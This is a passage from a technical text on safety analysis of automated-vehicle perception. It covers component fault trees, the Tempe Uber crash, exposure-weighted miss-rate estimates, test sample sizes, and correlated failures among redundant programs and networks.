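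The vehicle's tree goes further by specifying the type of pedestrian, but it does not replace such a test. Entering B only once prevents the analyst from counting the condition twice, but within B the two networks may still tend to miss the same people, such as those whose bodies are hidden by a large pram.

### Component fault trees

A fault tree for a whole vehicle soon becomes too large for one person to draw or check. *Component fault trees* divide it to match the system's design. As *ArChes* (2021) explains, each component has its own small tree with gates and basic events. An *output failure mode* describes a failure visible at one of the component's outputs, and an *input failure mode* describes one that arrives from another component. These failure modes connect the small trees, and removing them turns the model into a classic fault tree.

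In the two-channel vehicle, the camera channel would have the output failure mode "no usable report", which becomes an input failure mode of the braking software. Höfig and colleagues found that these connections also help teams question one another. If the braking team realises that a wrong position would be dangerous, it asks the camera team what could cause one, and the camera team has to investigate even if it had never considered the problem. In one of their industrial cases, however, the classic tree generated from the components was hard to follow, although it was logically identical to the hand-drawn one. This is a drawback when an authority has to approve the system.

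Component fault trees offer a simple way to avoid duplicate conditions. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) describes a system with two identical processors and one power supply. The analyst draws the processor's tree once and uses it twice, but models the supply as a separate component connected to both. Condition B should be modelled in the same way as the power supply. The analyst can add an element called "scene", with A, B and C as its outputs, and connect it to both channels. The analyst has to add the scene deliberately, because it does not appear in a diagram of the vehicle's parts. An analyst who follows the diagram strictly can only put B inside each channel.

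### Faults and deficiencies in one tree

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) extends component fault trees to cover failures that occur without a fault. Its *component fault and deficiency tree* adds deficiencies and mitigations. A *deficiency* is a functional insufficiency combined with its triggering condition. A *mitigation* is a measure against a failure or deficiency. An AND gate connects the mitigation to the rest of the component's tree, so the failure or deficiency affects the output only if the mitigation also fails.

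Zeller, who works at Siemens, tried the method on PANORover, a small vehicle that brakes automatically. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the results. Zeller analyzed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. This involved adding a fault tree for each component to an existing model of the rover's design, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and then checking the minimal cut sets for missing mitigations.

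According to Zeller, the method puts hardware faults and functional insufficiencies in one model that stays consistent with the design. Different experts can draw parts of the model, and later projects can reuse them. He also says analysts can use the method to show that all risks have been mitigated. The case study supports the narrower claim that an analyst can build such a tree for a small vehicle and use it to look for missing safeguards. A deficiency that nobody has identified does not appear in any cut set.

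Two of the open points Zeller lists matter for data gaps. He had no way yet to quantify deficiencies and suggested Bayesian networks as one possibility. He also questioned whether an insufficiency and its triggering condition should always be combined in one element, and conceded that separate elements sometimes work better. They work better when two channels share a data gap. If the camera component has a deficiency "misses people with wheeled objects at night" and the lidar component has another with the same triggering condition, B, each deficiency contains its own copy of B. The combined element is convenient when only one channel has the weakness, but B needs its own event once a second channel is affected.

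Zeller next planned to use the extended trees to assess obstacle detection in safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains that ran from 2022 to 2024 with 16 partners and a budget of 23 million euros. The project also developed other kinds of safety evidence. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) calls for a process in which developers repeatedly improve, verify and reassess the learned functions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates its method on a network that marks the track in camera images. The method is to set goals for each known type of weakness, derive requirements that engineers can verify, and collect evidence that the weakness is absent.

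This approach complements a fault tree. Engineers can use it to check one network for a weakness, while the tree shows what happens if the weakness remains and another channel also fails. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report lessons from the train project and still describe linking machine learning techniques to safety requirements as a challenge. Outside the project, Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025) address the quantitative analysis of fault trees for functional insufficiencies.

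### Where the tree form strains

*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, criticises classic fault trees for allowing only yes-or-no events, assuming a static system and leaving out probabilistic dependencies. The thesis combines fault trees with Bayesian networks. Gansch (2025) compares the two methods for a driving perception system. An analyst who keeps the classic fault tree can work around some of these limits by defining the events carefully.

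Detection is a matter of degree. A network may first report a person at 40 metres or at 15, and may place the person half a metre to one side. The tree therefore needs a threshold for what counts as a missed detection, and that threshold depends on the vehicle's speed. Assume that the vehicle reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h, so a first report at 15 metres is a miss at the higher speed but not at the lower one. The analyst can define a miss for the highest permitted speed, which is conservative, or draw separate branches for different speed ranges.

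An AND gate also ignores the order of events. Suppose the camera network misses a person for the first second and the lidar network misses them for the next. Both networks have missed the person at some point, but in every frame one of them detected the person. Whether the vehicle brakes depends on how the software combines reports over time, for example on whether it waits for several consecutive detections. The analyst should therefore define a miss over the whole encounter, as "no usable report before the last moment at which braking would work". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2025) provides a vocabulary for such definitions by describing sequences of errors and grouping them into patterns, but the fault tree still has to represent many different sequences with one yes-or-no event.

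Feedback is the hardest problem because a fault tree cannot contain loops; every path must run from causes to the top event. The vehicle's movements change what its sensors detect and how people behave, which changes what the vehicle does next. For example, a pedestrian may start to cross because the car has slowed down, or stop because it has not. A fault tree can describe at most one pass through such a loop, so the analyst should use simulation or STPA control diagrams for hazards that develop over several passes.

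### Testing the tree on the Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018 involved a person in condition B and more than one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, which is the figure Molloy and McDermid mention. Until then it had predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

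If the analyst had taken a "miss" to mean no detection at all, a tree whose only events are "camera network misses" and "lidar network misses" would not have described this crash. It would have needed the following branches.

| Branch | What happened at Tempe |
|---|---|
| A report exists, but its class keeps changing | The lidar-based class alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again |
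| The software predicts the wrong path | Each change erased the tracking history, and the design did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk |
| The software recognises the danger but withholds braking | It suppressed braking for one second, then planned only a gradual slowdown because it could no longer prevent the collision |
| The backup brakes do not act | Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving |
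| The human operator does not intervene | The operator was looking down until about one second before impact, with a television show streaming on a phone |

The third branch was important in its own right. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. At the maximum braking that Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. At the deceleration that police considered possible on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes take to build up force. Under Uber's limit, the software calculated that it could not avoid the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

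The vehicle nominally had three layers of protection joined by an AND gate: Uber's system, Volvo's system and the operator. Volvo's system was always off in automated mode, and an event that is certain can be removed from a cut set because it adds no obstacle to the accident. The loss of tracking history and the rules for withholding braking can be removed too, because they were fixed parts of the design. One cut set then has only three members: {a person crosses away from a crosswalk, the class keeps changing, the operator is not watching}.

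All three events were plausible. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber checked its video recordings infrequently but still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. It had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. A team that drew the tree before the crash could have found evidence for each event in Uber's records, though the right branches are easier to choose after an accident.

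It is less clear whether the crash involved a data gap. NTSB attributes the misclassification to the system's design, particularly its failure to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and not to missing training images. Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that this version contained other changes besides those to path prediction and emergency braking, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of better recognition from that of better planning.

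In the two-channel vehicle's tree, "miss" should therefore become "no usable report in time". A report whose class keeps changing counts as unusable if the software cannot predict the person's path from it. The analyst should also develop the branch from step 3, in which the braking software receives a usable report and does not act on it. Without these changes, the team could close the data gap with new images and still have a vehicle that detects the person but does not brake.

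## Estimating the probability of a data-gap failure

To estimate the probabilities in the tree, the analyst needs to know how often the vehicle meets each condition and how often each network misses a pedestrian in that condition.

### One channel, three conditions

A network's probability of a miss is the total probability of the inputs in which it misses the pedestrian, which is the sum of p(x) × m(x) over all inputs x. The analyst cannot compute this sum input by input, but can group the inputs by condition and add up each group separately.

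The exposure P(c) is the share of pedestrian encounters that fall under condition c. The miss rate under c is the sum of p(x) × m(x) over the inputs in c, divided by P(c). Multiplying the two gives that group's part of the total, so

P(miss) = P(A) × P(miss given A) + P(B) × P(miss given B) + P(C) × P(miss given C).

The formula is exact if every encounter falls under one condition and no more than one. A miss again means that the network gives no usable report in time. With invented figures, which apply to the camera network and the lidar network alike, the calculation looks like this:

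| Condition | Exposure | Miss rate | Exposure × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary encounters | 98.9% | 0.001 | 0.000989 |
| B, wheeled object at night | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001000 |
| C, unlisted conditions | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.000500 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.002489 |

Each network misses about 1 pedestrian in 400. The rate of 0.1 under B matches the lidar network's 3 misses in 30 staged crossings. The camera network missed 9 in 30, so using 0.1 for it assumes that retraining has lowered its rate to the same level. Both figures for C are illustrative assumptions, and the size of the unlisted remainder has to be estimated separately.

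Conditions B and C make up 1.1% of encounters but cause 60% of the misses. If further retraining lowered the miss rate under B to 0.001, the total miss rate would fall by 40%, to 0.001499. Eliminating every miss in ordinary encounters would lower it by about as much, but the network already succeeds in 999 of every 1,000 of those encounters.

### Where the exposures come from

Salay and colleagues use the same formula to break down the rate of hazardous misperceptions within a driving scenario, such as waiting to turn left. They divide the scenario by *perception-only conditions*, such as lighting, rain or the colour of an object, which affect what the network detects but do not restrict how the car drives. They suggest using CV-HAZOP to find these conditions and estimating how often each occurs from weather bureau data for rain and visibility and from sales statistics for vehicle colours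 and shapes. They warn that these figures vary with geography.

The frequency must also fit the scenario. Darkness is probably no more common at intersections than elsewhere, so one figure for darkness can be used for several scenarios. Rain is more common when the road is slippery, so a slippery-road scenario needs its own figure for rain. For the two-channel vehicle, the team needs the share of pedestrian encounters that involve a wheeled object at night. The share of driving hours after dark would be a poor substitute, because the vehicle may meet few pedestrians then.

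In Salay and colleagues' scheme, a nominal case covers everything outside the listed conditions, and its exposure is what remains after subtracting theirs. In the running example, the nominal case would combine A and C. A team that measured its miss rate on ordinary scenes would apply 0.001 to 99% of encounters and get a total of 0.00199, which is a fifth too low.

If the vehicle moves to a district where 5% of encounters fall under B and 94.9% under A, the total rises to 0.006449, about 2.6 times the original figure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two tasks. The paper notes that automated vehicles likewise need probabilities within their operating domain, not just a list of possible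 scenarios.

### Why the average on a test set is the wrong input

Developers usually report a network's average miss rate on a test set. Entering that number in the tree can give a wrong estimate, because the average weights each condition by its share of the test images, which can differ greatly from its share of encounters.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test data, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained that figure by reweighting the results to match this ratio.

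Reweighting works only for conditions that the test set contains. Suppose the team sets aside 10,000 pedestrians from its own, mostly daytime, recordings, with 9,990 from A, 10 from B and none from C. It can expect about 11 misses, a miss rate of 0.0011, which is less than half the true rate of 0.002489. The team could give B its proper weight, but it would be estimating the miss rate under B from only 10 people, and there is a 35% chance that the network would detect all of them. Reweighting cannot account for C because the test set has no examples of it. A test set ten times as large from the same drives would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

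Reweighting also requires the test examples for each condition to be representative of it. For example, a miss rate measured only at unlit crossings may be wrong for B, which also includes lit roads. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the operating domain into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

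Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show with real images that an average detection rate can conceal a much lower rate in particular conditions. They trained an object detector on the BDD100K road scenes and counted how many labelled people it found in the validation images. It found 16,101 of 24,650 (65%) overall and the same share on clear days, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The count gives equal weight to a distant, mostly hidden person and one directly ahead, so these figures are not rates of hazardous failure.

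Their method keeps a separate estimate for each situation and weights it by how often the situation occurs. The overall figure remained 65% because the frequencies came from the same images, but the measure of uncertainty was about 21 times as large as for the simple average. It was larger because it reflects the poorly tested situations and the uncertain frequencies. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted figure still does not account for situations nobody has encountered or thought of, so it leaves out C from the two-channel vehicle example.

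### How many encounters without a miss are enough

Suppose the developers retrain the camera network again and want to show that it now misses at most 1% of people under B. If its true miss rate were q, it would get through n independent encounters without a miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team chooses n so that a network with a miss rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

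0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The team therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. For a small maximum rate q, the required number n is roughly 3 ÷ q, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. If one miss occurs, the number needed to show a rate of at most 1% rises from 299 to 473.

Salay and colleagues instead calculate the upper bound for 99% confidence by adding 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n) to the observed miss rate m, where n is the number of encounters. With 30 misses in 300 encounters, the bound is about 14.5%. With no misses, the formula gives zero however few encounters the team has tested, so it is unsuitable in that case.

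If the vehicle meets pedestrians at random, most of them will not belong to the condition under test:

| Where the team wants to show a miss rate of at most 1% | Share of encounters | Random encounters needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters together | 100% | 299 |
| B, wheeled object at night | 1% | 29,900 |
| C, unlisted conditions | 0.1% | 299,000 |

The random sample of real encounters in the first row includes unlisted conditions in their true proportion, so it puts an upper bound on the overall miss rate without anyone having to name those conditions. But 299 random encounters include only about three from B, and there is a 74% chance that they include none from C. The result therefore provides almost no information about either condition, and it no longer holds if the exposures change.

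The team also cannot tell which recordings belong to C until someone notices a condition missing from the list, and the team then moves that condition out of C into its own branch.

For a best estimate rather than an upper limit, Werling and colleagues recommend (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). The formula assumes that every miss rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the test. After 299 encounters without a miss, it gives 0.33%, well below the 1% upper limit that the team can claim with 95% confidence. Before any test, it gives 0.5, the value assumed for C, but this follows from the formula's assumption and is not evidence about the network.

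Miss rates estimated from small tests are uncertain. The lidar network missed 3 of 30 staged crossings, for which the formula gives a rate of 12.5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 24%. Changing B from 0.1 to 0.24 raises the channel's total from 0.002489 to 0.003889. The analyst should therefore record the number of encounters used to estimate each rate.

Vehicles already on the road can supply more encounters, but their records may omit details such as the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends including the resulting uncertainty in the calculation and derives worst-case confidence limits for such records.

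### Staged tests and simulation

Werling and colleagues use the term *approval trap* for building a vehicle first and then trying to prove its safety solely by driving it, which would take a large fleet many years. On a test track, a team can stage rare conditions instead of waiting for them. In their example, the team re-enacts a scene in which a vehicle partly blocks the lane 1,000 times. Data from customers' cars show how the other vehicle's position and angle vary together with the approaching car's speed, and the team draws the settings for each run at random from that distribution. Because each setting is then as common on the track as on the road, the share of failures on the track can serve as an estimate for the road. Deliberately extreme settings would reveal weaknesses but would not give this estimate.

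For B, 299 staged crossings could replace 29,900 random encounters, but the team has to assume that the network responds to a dummy on a track as it would to a person in a street. A dummy may reflect laser pulses differently from a person, and a track lacks the parked cars and shop windows of a real street. The team can partly check this assumption by also staging ordinary crossings and comparing the miss rate with that on real roads, where ordinary crossings are common. It also has to assume that it varies every setting that matters. If every run uses the same pram and coat, 299 crossings provide little evidence about other prams and coats.

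Simulation makes it easy to test thousands of crossings, but it adds the assumption that the network treats computer-generated images and point clouds like real ones. If it does not, ten thousand simulated crossings without a miss put a very tight bound on the miss rate in the simulator but none on the miss rate in the street. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider simulation necessary but require that developers can justify its realism, that it covers enough scenarios, and that some real-world tests confirm its results.

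Neither method can test C, whose conditions nobody has named.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Conditions such as B are broad, and the miss rate may vary a good deal within them. Dong and colleagues apply the exposure formula to much smaller parts of the input space, which they call *cells*:

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (operational weight × failure rate in the cell).

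The operational weight is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The estimate takes four steps:

1. *Choose the cell size.* The researchers measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that, so that one correct label should apply throughout each cell.
2. *Estimate the weights.* They fit a smooth probability distribution to data from operation, which gives more weight to cells near many observed inputs.
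3. *Estimate the failure rates.* They draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the network's answer differs from the cell's correct label.
4. *Combine the results.* They add up the products and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to an upper limit for the total.

They first tried this on an artificial task, classifying points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average failure rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% with operational weights. The weights raised the figure because most errors occurred near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

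Images have far too many possible cells for this, so the researchers use another network to compress each image into a few numbers and estimate from these how common each kind of image is. They then test a random sample of small neighbourhoods around existing images.

Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment, such as pipelines, and docks by itself. A HAZOP study identified misclassification as a possible cause of collisions, and the researchers made it a basic event in a fault tree and used the cell model to estimate its probability. The vehicle's network recognises six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The estimate stabilised as the researchers sampled more neighbourhoods, and it was lower for a network trained to resist small disturbances in the image. On a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the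 same kind of training reduced the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that it may have made the network less reliable.

The researchers could not say whether the underwater vehicle's failure probability was low enough. They suggest comparing it with the performance of human divers and remote operators but note that records of that performance may be lacking. The model also covers only classification, not whether the network locates an object correctly or detects it in time, both of which are essential when the object is a pedestrian in the road.

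The model depends on seven stated assumptions, two of which are especially doubtful when there are data gaps. The first is that the data represent actual use. Dong and colleagues concede that developers often collect balanced training data instead, and suggest correcting for this with weights, expert knowledge or simulated data. If the data contain no people with prams at night, the model gives such scenes little or no weight.

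The second concerns empty cells, which have no labelled examples. The model treats the network's most frequent prediction in the cell as the correct label, assuming that the network does better than random guessing everywhere. If the network consistently classifies wheelchair users as street furniture, the model will treat "street furniture" as the correct label in a cell that contains only images of wheelchair users, and the measured failure rate will be close to zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a network performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label such cells. The model is therefore better suited to refining the estimate for A than to estimating B or C.

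### Applying a threshold under a new condition

Developers often want to reuse a result from one condition in another. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (October 2026) tested when this is justified for networks that detect cars in lidar point clouds. Each detector combined four networks trained from different random starting points. Uncertainty was higher when the networks' estimates of a car's position or size differed more, or when confidence that a car was present was lower. The detector rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a chosen threshold.

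The performance target limited the average share of accepted detections in each frame that were wrong. The study therefore measured false reports, which can cause ghost braking, but not missed objects. The researchers chose a threshold that met the limit under one condition, with an error probability of 5%, and used it unchanged under another. They compared near with far distances and clear weather with rain. As a control, they compared two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector.

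From the data for the second condition, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Position of the interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below the limit | Use the threshold, provided enough real cars still reach the software that plans the car's movements |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Choose another threshold, restrict the operating domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle |
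| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

If even the strictest threshold failed under the first condition, there was nothing to transfer.

Before computing any outcomes, Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They then analysed the data twice, first treating every frame as independent and then treating each continuous recording as one unit. The second analysis is sounder because successive frames show the same cars, road and weather; in nuScenes, the labelled frames are only half a second apart.

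| | Counting frames | Counting recorded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers with a clear outcome (applicable or not applicable) | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| Transfers found not applicable | Some, after changes of distance, weather or dataset | None |
| Minimum amount of data for the 1% target | Reached under every condition | Not reached |
| Minimum amount of data for the 0.1% target | Not reached | Not reached |

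The zero-failure bound sets the minimum sample size. For the 1% target, each condition needs 299 independent units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, because the test allows only half the error probability. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 24 are daytime scenes with rain, and the KITTI set has 45 drives. With each sequence counted as one unit, neither dataset was large enough to show that any of the three targets was met. All five clear outcomes were "applicable", and all came from nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%.

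The results for frames are weaker evidence, but they still show that transfers can fail. At the 1% target, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, using the indicator based on position and size, failed in all five random splits of the data. Some transfers between near and far distances failed in one or three of the five splits. Transfers from clear weather to rain failed only at the exploratory limits. The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so the study does not show that rain caused these failures.

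Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% target, it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector that rejects almost everything makes few false reports, but the vehicle then does not react to real cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, on missed objects.

They also found that a common quality measure can fail to reveal the problem. It describes how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one indicator, it rose slightly from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. But with a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. In rain, wrong detections were more common and were distributed differently over the frames, and the measure accounts for neither change.

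The exact figures apply only to these detectors, which matched 40% of the labelled cars on nuScenes. The difference between frames and sequences also matters elsewhere, including in the staged tests of the two-channel vehicle. At 10 frames per second, a five-second crossing produces 50 frames, so a team could collect 299 frames without a miss from six crossings. Six crossings without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of 39% at 95% confidence. If the team stops there, the outcome for the retrained camera network under B is "not determined". The analyst then has no grounds for replacing 0.1 with the hoped-for 0.01, so the channel's total stays at 0.002489 instead of falling to 0.001589.

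## Testing independence and modelling shared failures

The camera network and the lidar network each miss 0.002489 of all pedestrians, and the vehicle overlooks a person only if both do. An analyst who treats the channels as independent multiplies the two totals and gets 0.0000062, or 6.2 joint misses per million encounters. Multiplying within each condition and then adding up gives a very different answer:

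| Condition | Exposure | Camera miss rate × lidar miss rate | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary encounters | 98.9% | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 |
| B, wheeled object at night | 1% | 0.1 × 0.1 | 100 |
| C, unlisted conditions | 0.1% | 0.5 × 0.5 | 250 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 351 |

The result is about 57 times higher, although this calculation also assumes that the networks miss people independently within each condition. The networks fail together so often because pedestrians in B and C are hard for both to detect. The lidar network therefore misses 14% of the people the camera network misses, but only 0.25% of all pedestrians.

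### Variation in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and a voter adopts the majority result. They proved that if some inputs are harder than others, the programs can be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Let the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), be the proportion of all teams that might do the job whose program would fail on x.

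1. Choose two teams at random. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Average over the inputs that the programs meet in use. Writing E for this average, P(both fail) = E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An analyst who assumes independence gets the squared mean. Because a variance is never negative, on average this assumption never overestimates joint failures. It is exact only if practically every input is equally difficult, however reliable the programs are.

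Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin's overall probability of tails is 0.5, so both would show tails with probability 0.25 if the results were independent. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the probability of tails across the two conditions.

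For the vehicle, the miss rate under each condition corresponds to θ. The squared mean contributes 6.2 joint misses per million and the variance contributes 344.8, for a total of 351.

Difficulty can also vary within a condition. Suppose half the people in B are mostly hidden behind large prams. Each network misses 19% of these people and 1% of the others, so the average miss rate under B is still 10%. The joint miss rate under B is then (0.19² + 0.01²) ÷ 2 = 0.0181 instead of 0.01, and the total rises from 351 to 432 per million. The figure of 351 is therefore correct only if difficulty is uniform within each condition.

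If more than half of the teams would write programs that fail on some input, adding more programs to a majority vote makes the vote less likely to be right about that input. This could easily happen with several networks that were all trained without examples of some condition.

The theorem describes the average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair can do better or worse. A manufacturer has one camera network and one lidar network, so it still needs to test that pair.

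### When deliberate diversity helps

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to teams that use different methods, and so may find different inputs difficult. With θ_K for the camera network and θ_L for the lidar network, the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_K] × E[θ_L] + Cov(θ_K, θ_L).

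The covariance is positive if conditions that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each network tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair is then more reliable than independence would predict. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a negative covariance unlikely, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even without one. Because (θ_K − θ_L)² is never negative, E[θ_K × θ_L] is at most the average of E[θ_K²] and E[θ_L²], so a mixed pair does no worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs.

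The next table applies this to the vehicle. Each network's total miss rate is 0.002489 in every row, and only the overlap between the networks' weak conditions changes. Outside its weak conditions, each network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

| Weak conditions | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Both networks are weak in B and C | 351 |
| The camera network is weak in B, the lidar network in a different 1% of encounters, and both in C | 253 |
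| The networks have no weak condition in common | 4 |

The figure in the last row is below the 6.2 expected under independence because the covariance is negative. In the middle row, the developers have made the networks complementary in every condition they know about. Nearly all the remaining joint misses come from C, because developers can deliberately separate only the weaknesses they have identified.

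### Experiments with separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on how much difficulty varies in practice. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

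The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

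Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem, for which the programs had at most 1,004 lines. They add that several versions together may still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The most common error was to calculate the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million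 inputs from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst groups of three failed 419 times. Voting removed an error only when just one of the three programs made it.

A broader study found the same pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve language models on 224 programming problems. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on tests of extreme or unusual inputs, 71.78% did. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional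 solution made almost no difference.

These results rule out the argument that two networks fail independently merely because separate teams developed them, but they do not provide a figure for shared failures in the vehicle. The programs in each experiment received identical inputs, whereas a camera and a lidar measure different properties of a scene, which may make their failures less alike. The shared errors also came mostly from misunderstood geometry or difficult special cases, and none of the experiments tested the effect of removing a condition from a training set.

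Developers who can choose among several candidate networks could select two that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a similar approach on 38 language models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how differently the models construct their answers to open-ended questions, then formed groups of five that differed as much as possible. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain was modest, and the test involved text, not perception.

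### Experiments with neural networks

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures the correlation between the errors of networks that classify images. The correlation is 0 if two networks err independently and 1 if they always err on the same images. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.73 on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Using different starting weights, or adding a layer to one network, hardly changed these figures.

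Separate training data lowered the correlation to 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs, but the networks also became less accurate. For two networks with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). Putting the published averages into this formula gives the following:

| Images and training data | Error rate of each network | Correlation | Both wrong |
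|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same data | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate data | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs, same data | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Photographs, separate data | 33.7% | 0.65 | 26% |

Separate data did not reduce joint errors for the letters, and it increased them for the photographs. A team that reports only the lower correlation could therefore present a change for the worse as an improvement.

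The researchers also tried to remove the correlation by penalising each network during training for repeating the other's wrong answers. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of the combined networks by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from more than 91% to about 72%.

Different views of the same object worked better. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. However, each network was much less accurate, and viewing angles are only a rough substitute for different physical sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar.

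The experiments also did not study data gaps, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. If two networks are both trained without images of wheelchair users, their errors on wheelchair users may be more strongly correlated than these averages suggest.

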